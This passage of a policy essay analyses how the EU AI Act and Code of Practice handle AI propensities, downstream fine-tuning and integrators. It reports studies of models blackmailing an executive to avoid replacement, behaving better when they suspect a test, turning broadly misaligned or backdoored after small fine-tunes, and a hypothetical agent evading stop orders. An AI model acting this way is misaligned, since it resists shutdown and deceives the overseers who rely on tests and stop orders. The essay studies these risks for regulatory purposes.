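All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which the Code doesn't take for granted. Its list of capabilities includes a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated, and Appendix 3.2 requires testers to minimise the risk that the model deceives them.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, by Lynch and colleagues (2025), put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned that the company planned to replace it and had the chance to blackmail an executive. In a variant of this scenario, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

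The model reached these conclusions itself, and the runs that looked more real to it may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and OpenAI provided stronger evidence in September 2025. They found that awareness of being tested caused models to take fewer covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, and that unawareness caused more. Special training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but they couldn't rule out that part of the fall came from the model's awareness of being tested.

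This finding weakens the laboratory's most reassuring number, the 0.04% evasion rate, because its retraining also cut a bad tendency dramatically. Suppose the retrained model suspects a test in half of the simulations and evades 0.01% of stop orders in those, and 0.07% in the rest. The average is still 0.04%, but the rate with customers could be nearly twice that. The laboratory couldn't detect such a split with only two evasions in 5,000 runs. More simulations of the same kind would narrow the statistical uncertainty around 0.04% but wouldn't bring the figure any closer to the rate with customers.

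Test awareness might also explain some of the gains in Emmerson and colleagues' simulated workplaces. A model that scored higher there may behave better when it has a realistic job to do, or the generated documents may have looked like a test to it. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What a result can support

A bad result usually supports a stronger claim than a good one. The hosting company's prompt showed that an ordinary instruction is enough to bring out the tendency to evade stop orders, and later good behaviour doesn't refute that unless the laboratory changes the model. A good result shows only that the tendency didn't appear often under the conditions tested.

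Tests can support a claim about a class of contexts if they are a fair sample of that class. For example, the laboratory could collect the sets of instructions and tools that fifty customers use, choose twenty at random, and test the model with each set. It could then estimate how often the model would evade stop orders for customers like these, and how much the rate varies between them. Twenty prompts written by its own engineers would be weaker evidence, because engineers in one office tend to think of similar instructions.

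Most of the benchmarks don't sample from a defined class of contexts. Sehwag and colleagues chose situations that put models under pressure, and Emmerson and colleagues generated theirs with a language model. Their rates therefore describe how models behave in those tests. Even so, pressure, names and wording change the rates enough to show that a rate from one narrow setting doesn't justify a claim about the model in general.

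### Is that enough for regulation?

A regulator has to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it can do that without a complete description of a model's tendencies. Officials in other fields routinely make such decisions with imperfect tests. Mougan and colleagues suggest that an evaluation is informative enough to require if it is realistic, sensitive to meaningful changes, specific to the risk, and rigorous as a measurement. None of these criteria requires certainty, and a varied set of tests with customers' real instructions could meet all four.

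They also propose starting with cheap, simple tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. This makes good sense for their worked example, the capability to discover software vulnerabilities, because a model that can't find a flaw when testers point to it is unlikely to find one on its own. The approach works much less well for propensities. A model that obeys every stop order in a simple test may still disobey one under a deadline, so a good result at the first stage is a poor reason to stop testing. It would be better to include realistic settings in the first round.

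Showing at 95% confidence that an evasion rate is below 0.5% in one setting takes about 600 runs with no evasion. For twenty customers' settings that is 12,000 runs, which a well-funded provider could manage. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean runs in each setting, or 600,000 altogether. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations, so a provider would have to run much of this testing in parallel.

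How a provider reports the results matters as well. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the system that people would use, including its prompts, tools and safeguards. Every score comes with a confidence interval, and a few results override the average. For instance, a system that takes unsafe actions in 20% of cases or more gets the lowest band for safety, however well it does elsewhere. That threshold is forty times the laboratory's limit, so it would catch only the worst systems. Raza and colleagues still have to validate their framework across deployment contexts.

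Good testing would let a provider vouch, at a stated level of confidence, for a limited claim, such as that its model evades fewer than 0.5% of stop orders under instructions like those its customers use. That is enough to reject a model with an obvious problem and to compare two versions of the same model. It isn't enough for behaviours so rare that no feasible number of tests would show them, which matters a great deal if a single occurrence could be catastrophic. A provider also can't vouch for a model that may behave better when its inputs look like a test, unless the provider has separate evidence of how often that happens.

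Some of that evidence can come only after release, when a provider can check its predictions against the monitoring that the Code requires. The laboratory expects 232 evasions among 100,000 stop orders. If its customers report 240, its tests were probably a fair proxy for real use. If they report 900, either the customers use the model in ways the laboratory didn't sample, or the model behaved better in the tests than it does in use.

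## Who answers for a propensity that appears after someone else modifies the model?

The laboratory mostly tests and monitors the model it sells itself. Suppose a maintenance contractor fine-tunes the server-management model on 5,000 records of its own past jobs. The contractor keeps no logs of cancelled jobs, so in every record the work continues to the end. The fine-tuned model handles the contractor's customers' systems better than the original did, but it evades 2% of stop orders instead of 0.04%. Nobody at the contractor wanted this, and nobody has tested for it. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

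The AI Act doesn't settle who must comply after someone else modifies a model, or what kind of modification creates a new model, as the law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission tried to answer these questions in its Guidelines.

### The one-third rule

Under the Guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and the compute figure as a rule of thumb.

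If the laboratory's model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tune of 10^22 FLOP, which is a lot for a small company, uses a thousandth of that. The contractor's fine-tune is far smaller. Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations per model parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. If the model has a trillion parameters and each of the 5,000 records is 600 tokens long, one pass through the records takes about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. The threshold is more than half a million times that.

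Many developers don't publish their training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* mentions an exception for modifiers that can't be expected to know the figure. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the fallback thresholds as a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The fallback for the laboratory's model is therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold that would apply if the modifier knew the real figure, so customers can become providers with less modification compute if the laboratory keeps its figure secret.

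| Change to a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Compute | Share of the original | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's 5,000 records | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.00006% | No |
| A large fine-tune | 10^22 | 0.03% | No |
| Months of further training | 5 × 10^24 | 17% | Only if it can't know the original's compute |
| Very heavy further training | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |

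The duties of a modifier who crosses the threshold depend on the original model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission limits them to documenting the changes and the new training data. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview. That makes sense, because the danger comes from a new tendency combined with abilities the model already had, so nobody could assess the change without the rest of the model.

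The first of these duties is to notify the Commission within two weeks at the latest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that a modification above the threshold triggers this duty. The modifier may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, so a company couldn't escape the rules by arguing that it had retrained the model to behave well.

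When a modifier becomes a provider, the original provider may still have duties, though their deadlines can differ. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the rules seem to have applied since 2 August 2025 to anyone who significantly changes an older model, while that model's original provider has until August 2027.

The contractor's version evades stop orders fifty times as often as the original, which could well be a significant change in systemic risk, but the compute used to modify it was half a million times below the threshold. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the contractor as a provider, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission will judge significance case by case. But the Commission's own FAQ says that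 modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A contractor who read that would reasonably conclude that it had no obligations as a provider. The Guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

### When the laboratory does the fine-tuning

If the laboratory trained its own model on the same 5,000 records and sold the result, the one-third rule wouldn't apply. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. It treats anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, as further development of the same model, whether before or after release. The April 2025 draft had left open the possibility that a provider's own modifications could create a new model, according to Orrick's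 *EU Commission* (2025).

The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. It can't treat a fine-tuned version as a separate, smaller model with fewer duties. If the laboratory had caused the rise in evasions, it would have had to deal with it, however little compute it had used. When the contractor causes the same rise, the Guidelines don't require anyone to assess that version before customers use it.

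This difference could tempt a provider to hand risky fine-tuning to someone else. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that a developer might set up a subsidiary to train on data that the rules forbid it to use itself. The words "on behalf of the provider" in the Guidelines probably close most of that loophole, but they wouldn't cover a real customer that fine-tunes a model for its own business, even on the provider's machines.

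### How little training it takes

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that a small fine-tune can change a model's propensities. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short coding examples in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

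Training on secure code didn't produce the misaligned answers, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples explained that it was for a security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide a flaw, and to have applied it well beyond code. In another version of the experiment, the misaligned answers appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen a normal model.

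GPT-4o's size isn't public, but on any plausible estimate this fine-tune used a tiny fraction of a third of its training compute.

Later work found the effect in other models and with other data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They also produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. A company that notices the problem can therefore fix most of it with little extra training.

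These experiments are limited evidence about ordinary customers. The training data was deliberately bad, and the measured behaviour was mostly what models wrote in reply to questions, not what they did with real tools. The effect was also much weaker in several of the open models that Betley and colleagues tested. The results give little reason to expect that a model fine-tuned on an accountancy firm's own correct letters would start praising dictators.

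Harmless data can cause smaller changes, though. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on benign, commonly used datasets accidentally weakened models' safety training, both in downloadable models and in models that customers access online. They cite another study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service until it acted on harmful instructions. They concede that verified cases of real harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. The evidence shows fairly clearly that small fine-tunes can change propensities, but not how often companies' fine-tunes do so.

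### What stays with the original provider

If the contractor isn't a provider, the remaining duties under Article 55 are the laboratory's, and several parts of the Code apply to modifications that the laboratory didn't make. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (getting past a model's safeguards with a clever prompt) as examples. The provider must take its release and distribution strategy into account, so a safeguard might be good enough for a model behind an online service but inadequate for one that anybody can download.

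Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test this robustness, and to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more its case for release depends on it. The provider must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got round it, and how likely it is to become less effective. The laboratory relied heavily on its retraining when it judged the model safe enough to sell, so it should test whether the effects of that retraining last after others train the model further.

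For example, it could take ten datasets like those its customers use, fine-tune a copy of the model on each, and repeat the stop-order simulations. Suppose eight copies still evade fewer than 0.1% of orders, but the two trained only on finished jobs evade more than 1%. The laboratory could then look for customer datasets without cancelled jobs and ask customers to include some, or add some itself.

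I think a provider must test against more than deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards, even though the Code refers to fine-tuning "attacks" and the contractor isn't attacking anything. Attacks are only the Code's examples, and a safeguard can also become less effective by accident. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would fail, and it is certainly foreseeable that customers will fine-tune a model sold for fine-tuning. The glossary also counts fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model.

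Accidental changes to a model need different tests from attacks. A tester who simulates an attack usually checks whether the model now answers requests it used to refuse. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o still refused most harmful requests, so that test would have missed most of what had changed.

A provider can't test every dataset that someone might use to fine-tune its model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. The provider has to allow for changes it can't predict, and the safety margin in Measure 4.1 must cover the chance that someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts the safeguards.

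The provider can also act after release, for example by tightening the licence or recalling the model. If customers fine-tune through the provider's own service, the provider can test each new version before deploying it. A version that evades 2% of stop orders would do so about twelve times in 600 simulations, so even a short test would almost certainly catch the contractor's problem.

The provisions on cooperating with modifiers are the weakest of these. In recital (e), signatories "recognise the importance" of cooperating with licensees, modifiers and integrators, possibly through agreements to share information. A recital explains the measures but doesn't add one. Measure 9.1 is firmer but narrower. It requires signatories to make it easier for modifiers to report serious incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels. It doesn't require the contractor to check whether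 its model has become harder to stop, or to report it if so.

### Weights that anyone can download

Most of these remedies depend on the provider keeping the weights private. If the laboratory publishes them, the contractor can fine-tune the model on its own machines, and the laboratory won't see the data, the new version or its customers. The laboratory can change the licence or stop offering the file, but it can't switch off downloaded copies, so a recall would depend on people deleting them voluntarily. Williams and colleagues conclude that many of the duties regulators could place on original developers would be impractical for open models.

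Open release doesn't exempt the provider. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for free and open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk. The Code treats release strategies and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails as possible sources of systemic risk, so a signatory has to consider both before it publishes the weights. One mitigation the Code suggests is withholding the weights at first. A provider could, for example, sell online access for six months, see how customers' fine-tuned versions behave, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

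For an open model, the safest assumption is that someone will remove any tendency the provider has trained in. The provider then has to show that the risk of release would be acceptable even if the model stopped refusing dangerous requests or obeying its operators. The decision therefore depends mainly on capability. A provider could more easily justify releasing a model that can manage servers for an hour than one that can do so for a week, whatever their tendencies.

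Relying on this assumption might keep useful models closed because of what a few people could do with them, and providers get little credit for safeguards that would survive most ordinary fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues also note that a company with access to open weights may be better able to find and fix a problem it has caused than one that works through someone else's online service. The Code allows open release but requires the provider to justify the risk before losing control of the copies.

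### The case for a compute threshold

The Commission uses a compute threshold mainly for practical reasons. A company usually knows roughly how much compute it has used, and can work out before it starts whether it will cross the threshold. The Commission wants conditions that are simple to check because so many actors have to check them. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023. If every organisation that modified a model had to write a risk framework and a Model Report, most would probably stop fine-tuning or ignore the rules. The AI Office couldn't supervise them all either.

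A modifier may also be poorly placed to assess the model. It often doesn't know how the original developer trained the model, and may have no access to the versions without safeguards that a proper assessment needs. The original developer has the staff, tests and money, so a threshold that exempts almost every modifier keeps the duties with the company best able to meet them.

The Commission has become more lenient over time. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the April draft would have set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for a modifier to become a provider. The fine-tune of 10^22 FLOP would have exceeded that threshold, but the contractor's would still have been more than a hundred times too small. Lowering the threshold would therefore make many companies providers but still miss the cases that matter most for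 propensities.

### What compute leaves out

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and doesn't claim that it tracks propensities. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a model on insecure code changed its character, while fine-tuning it on secure code with about the same compute didn't.

Compute is also a weaker proxy for capabilities than it looks. Williams and colleagues describe research by Davidson and others on cheap ways to improve a model after training, such as fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. Most of these raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On such a benchmark, a modifier could make the laboratory's model perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP while using a tiny fraction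 of the compute that would make the modifier a provider.

Some changes use almost no compute, such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Pacchiardi and colleagues list quantisation among the changes that affect a model's behaviour, but neither compute nor training data measures how large the change is.

A relative threshold also lets modifiers use more compute as models grow. If a future model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP on it and stay well below the threshold. That is five times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk for a model trained from scratch.

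The best defence of the threshold is that it is meant to decide who takes on a provider's full set of duties, not to find dangerous modifications. The original provider is supposed to deal with modifications below it. That works tolerably well when the provider controls access to the model and tests what its customers build, but badly for open weights, where the provider can't see how the model's propensities have changed and the modifier has no duty to check.

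### Measuring the change in behaviour instead

Pacchiardi and colleagues assess a modification by how much it changes the model's behaviour, rather than by how much work went into it. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which published it as the opinion of outside experts and not as the Commission's position.

The experts' preferred method scores both versions on a few broad abilities and adds up the differences. If the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 4 on four abilities and the modified version scores 4, 3, 5 and 4.5, the distance is 0.5. Because the differences are added up, a series of small changes in the same direction counts in full, so several modifiers in a row couldn't each make a change too small to matter. The experts set no threshold because they regard that as a choice for policymakers.

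On this measure the contractor would still escape. Its version evades stop orders fifty times as often as the original, but the two have almost the same abilities, so the distance between them is close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize that a system's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile to the comparison but leave that for future work.

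Their other method might suit propensities better. It gives both versions the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree, after subtracting the agreement that two unrelated models of equal accuracy would show by chance. In simplified form,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two versions agree on 90% of questions and chance alone would give 60%, then κ is 0.75. The experts rank this method lower for deciding whether a model is new, since the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. That could be an advantage for propensities, because a regulator could choose only questions about stop orders, honesty with operators and the use of passwords. But a model may choose the right answer in a quiz and behave differently on a server, so simulations would be better evidence.

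The experts also suggest a compromise in which researchers would study the most popular kinds of modification, measure how much each one changes behaviour, and derive simple thresholds from the results. Companies would still have a definite number to check in advance. But at least for propensities, the content of the data used to modify a model can matter more than the amount.

The European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) states that the series containing this study informed the Guidelines. The Commission still chose compute as its criterion, but promised to keep looking for others that are easy to use, especially for smaller companies.

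### Duties for some modifiers

Williams and colleagues propose that regulators start with the original developers, requiring them to consider how others might modify their models, work out which modifications would make the risk unacceptable, and put safeguards in place where feasible. Modifiers would at first get only voluntary guidance. If real harm from modified models still accumulated, regulators could extend requirements to a small group of modifiers.

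Their sketch of that group uses other criteria besides compute. The original model must already be subject to regulation. The modifier must also either have significantly altered its safeguards "intentionally or knowingly" or have other reasons to believe that the change could have made the risk unacceptable. These might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability on high-risk tasks, or the use of a lot of compute. A modifier in this group would have to register with the authority and show either that its change hadn't raised the risk too far or that it had dealt with the increase.

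The proposed rule would cover someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from a downloaded model, however little compute that takes, which the one-third rule doesn't. It would probably miss the contractor, who altered nothing knowingly and has no reason to suspect a problem. The obvious remedy is for the laboratory to warn in its licence that training only on finished jobs makes the model harder to stop. A contractor that trained it that way anyway would then fall within the proposed rule.

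The laboratory could also supply its stop-order simulations with the model. The Code already suggests offering tools that help others reduce systemic risk. Requiring the contractor to run the simulations after fine-tuning a model with systemic risk, and to tell the provider if the results are bad, would cost it far less than a full assessment. This would work even for open weights, as long as the modifier was willing to comply. Neither the Code nor the Guidelines requires this, so the contractor currently has to run the simulations only if its contract or another law says so. The Guidelines don't apply to liability law, under which the contractor might still have to pay if its agent ignored a stop order and damaged a customer's servers.

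## What falls to the companies that build products on the model?

Most of the laboratory's customers don't change the model's weights. The bank and the hosting company write instructions, connect tools and decide how closely staff watch the product. These choices can matter as much as fine-tuning. The hosting company's instructions alone raised the rate at which the model evaded stop orders from 0.04% to 1.2%. But the choices use no training compute, so they can't make an integrator a model provider under the one-third rule. The Code doesn't bind integrators, and their duties come from the AI Act's rules on AI systems and depend mainly on what the product is for.

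### What an integrator owes

The Act probably treats the bank's customer assistant as an ordinary system, so the bank has few duties for it. Article 50 requires the bank to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to mark the text or images the system generates so that software can recognise them as artificial. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, companies whose products were on the market before 2 August 2026 get four more months to add these marks. Neither duty concerns what the assistant tends to do, so a customer who knows she is talking to a machine may still believe an interest rate it invents.

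The Act demands much more of high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, make the systems accurate and robust, and design them so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The Omnibus recitals list the risks these requirements address, including bias, poor robustness and "unpredictable model behaviour". These requirements are the closest the Act comes to making an integrator answer for a propensity.

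If the hosting company's agent were high-risk, evading 1.2% of stop orders would arguably breach the stop-button requirement. The company couldn't defend itself by blaming the laboratory's model, because the requirement applies to the finished system.

It is unclear whether the agent would be high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, and the hosting company maintains servers for electricity companies. But under the Omnibus recitals, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a system meant solely for automation or efficiency doesn't qualify. The hosting company could therefore influence the classification by how it describes its product. However, the definition in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital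 Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, which might still include the agent.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. According to the recitals, technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The recitals don't specify whether a rewritten system prompt is a significant change. A bank that launched a loan assistant in November 2027 could therefore argue that it may keep revising the prompt without ever coming under the rules.

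Once a system falls under the high-risk rules, the Act judges changes to it by their effect. A "substantial modification" is one that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A one-sentence change to a system prompt could meet that test. These rules are therefore better suited to propensities than the compute threshold for modified models, but they cover only a small share of products.

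### What an integrator is owed

Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires a model provider to give companies that build the model into their products the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. This must include at least the items listed in Annex XII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces. The list begins with the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of system it can be built into and the acceptable use policy.

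*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) divides this duty into two steps. The provider first sends integrators the parts of its documentation meant for them. It must then answer their requests for any other information they need to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their product, normally within 14 days.

Signatories can document their models with the *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators. None of its fields covers propensities, capabilities, limitations or test results.

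| Subject | Do integrators receive it unasked? | Can the AI Office request it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the provider intends or restricts | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of system the model should or shouldn't go into | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider cleaned and processed its data | Yes | Yes |
| What the provider designed the model to optimise for | No | Yes |
| Steps to address bias in the training data | No | Yes |
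| Propensities, capabilities and test results | No field | No field |

The last row makes little difference to the AI Office, which receives the Model Report under the Safety and Security Chapter. An integrator has no right to that report. It may be able to read a public summary, but signatories must publish one only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

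An integrator can learn from the form that the laboratory advises against using the model for unattended maintenance, if the laboratory chose to write that, but not that the model evades 5% of stop orders when a deadline is an hour away. The entry on what the model was designed to optimise for might have hinted at this, since the laboratory's early training exercises rewarded finishing jobs, but that entry is intended only for the authorities.

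The hosting company has to request the figure. The laboratory could reply that a propensity is neither a capability nor a limitation, since the Safety and Security Chapter lists propensities separately from capabilities. This argument is weak because the Act uses "limitations" without defining it, and a tendency to keep working after a stop order plainly limits what a company can safely do with a model. The laboratory has a better argument if the answer would reveal trade secrets, which both the Act and the Transparency Chapter protect.

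The greater difficulty is that a company has to know what to ask. A company that already suspects the problem might ask how often the model ignores a stop order when its instructions forbid it to abandon a job. Most integrators would ask something vaguer and get a vaguer answer. Waiting to be asked also probably does not satisfy the Act, because Article 53(1)(b) requires the information itself to give integrators a good understanding of the model, and the Annex XII items are only a minimum. A provider that completed the form, received no requests and did not disclose a serious tendency could have followed the Transparency Chapter while falling short of the Act.

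An integrator can also run its own tests of the model, using its product's instructions and tools. These tests may be better evidence about the product than anything the laboratory could send. But showing that a behaviour occurs in less than 0.5% of runs takes 600 runs in which it never occurs, which is a lot for a small firm. Most firms would also need the laboratory's help to know which behaviours to test for.

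### What the provider learns from its customers

Information also has to flow back to the provider. Signatories must monitor their models after release, including for propensities, and Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods for this in Measure 3.5. Signatories must consider these methods but needn't use them all. They include collecting users' feedback, paying outsiders to find flaws, talking to the people affected, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and tracking breaches of the model's use restrictions.

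How much a provider can see depends on how it offers the model. If the hosting company's agent calls the model over the internet, the provider's servers receive the system prompt, the stop order and the model's reply. The provider might then notice that the model carried on after the order, unless the contract forbids it to keep or read logs. It wouldn't see whether a technician shut the agent down a minute later. If the hosting company downloads the weights and runs the model itself, the provider sees none of this.

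At the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed monitoring models after release with the companies that have signed the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office explained how analysing a model's use can support this monitoring, contribute to the assessment of systemic risk and complement tests before release. In this account, the Office described usage analysis as helpful but did not make any particular method compulsory. Measure 3.5 had required monitoring from the start, although Digital Magazin, which dates the Office's own report of the meeting to 3 August, concludes that providers must now observe how customers use their models and can no longer rely on one round of tests.

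The AI Office can also request the signatory's description of how its model is integrated into AI systems, and that description must be detailed and up to date. But Measure 10.1 covers only integrations the signatory knows about and doesn't oblige it to look for others, so a signatory could keep its description short by asking its customers few questions. The duty to monitor limits this, because monitoring that deliberately avoided finding out how customers used the model would hardly be "appropriate".

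The third source is reports of serious incidents. Under Measure 9.1, the signatory must tell modifiers, integrators and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents to it, the AI Office or national authorities. It must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. The deadlines for reporting an incident to the AI Office start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property. An integrator that doesn't tell the signatory about an incident can therefore delay the signatory's report considerably.

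Measure 9.1 covers serious incidents, but a propensity mostly appears in events too minor to qualify. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A server job that runs ten minutes past a stop order is none of these. If 500 similar customers each issued 200 stop orders a year and the model evaded 0.23% of them, nearly two-thirds of the customers would see no evasion in a given year, and most of the others would see one and probably take it for a glitch. Only the laboratory could recognise the pattern across the roughly 230 evasions, but nobody is required to report them to it.

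Integrators can also reach the AI Office by lodging a complaint under Article 89(2) that a model provider has infringed the Act. The complaint must name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the integrator believes the provider has broken them. The Office can then demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model. But Article 89 doesn't require the Office to act on a complaint, and it sets no deadline for an answer. A complaint also has to allege an infringement, so it doesn't suit a company that has noticed something odd but doesn't know who is at fault.

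### When the provider and the integrator are the same company

If the laboratory sells a server agent built on its own model, most of these information problems disappear because it knows the system prompt and the tools. Under Measure 3.5, it must monitor the model as part of that agent. It must also meet the Code's duties for the model and the Act's duties for the system.

The 2026 amendments give the AI Office exclusive competence to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026. They cover deployers (companies that use an AI system in their work) only if the deployers belong to the same group. If an electricity company bought an agent from a laboratory that also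 developed the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory and a national authority would supervise the electricity company.

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include AI in products under EU safety law, certain high-risk systems, and systems used in law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions. A bank that trained its own model and used it to build a loan assistant would therefore answer to the AI Office for the model but to a national authority for the assistant. A single tendency, such as a bias against certain surnames, could still come under both regulators.

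The amendments also cover AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, such as Grok on X, which xAI bought in 2025. On 26 January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It set out to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into the platform. X has to manage those risks whether the fault lies in the model's weights, its instructions or the filters on its output.

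Under the Omnibus recitals, the platform law's risk assessments and audits remain the first step for AI systems of this kind, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The two sets of officials should coordinate and take account of each other's fines. But they may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An official who learned from a platform audit that Grok tended to produce such images would need the company's agreement to use that finding in a case about the model.

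The same amendments added a ban that comes close to regulating a propensity directly. From December 2026, companies may not market an AI system if non-consensual intimate images of real people are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless they have reasonable safeguards against it. The ban depends on what the system will foreseeably produce, and according to the recitals, it shouldn't stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate images. Examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse and careful prompt design. The ban applies to the provider of the system, so an integrator must comply even if another company trained the model.

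### Four cases

In the first case, the integrator writes unsafe instructions, as the hosting company did. The laboratory has to assess foreseeable instructions like these, and may have to update its Model Report if the results are bad. Unless the hosting company's agent is high-risk, the AI Act doesn't require the company to test its instructions before using them on an electricity company's servers, although its contract or liability law may give it good reason to.

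The second case is an added tool, such as the bank's mailing tool. Email is so common that the laboratory has to consider it when it assesses the model. But if the hosting company wrote a tool for one client's old billing system, only that company knows what the tool can reach, so it is clearly better placed than the laboratory to judge the risk. For an ordinary system, though, the Act doesn't require the company to judge that risk or to tell the laboratory that the tool exists.

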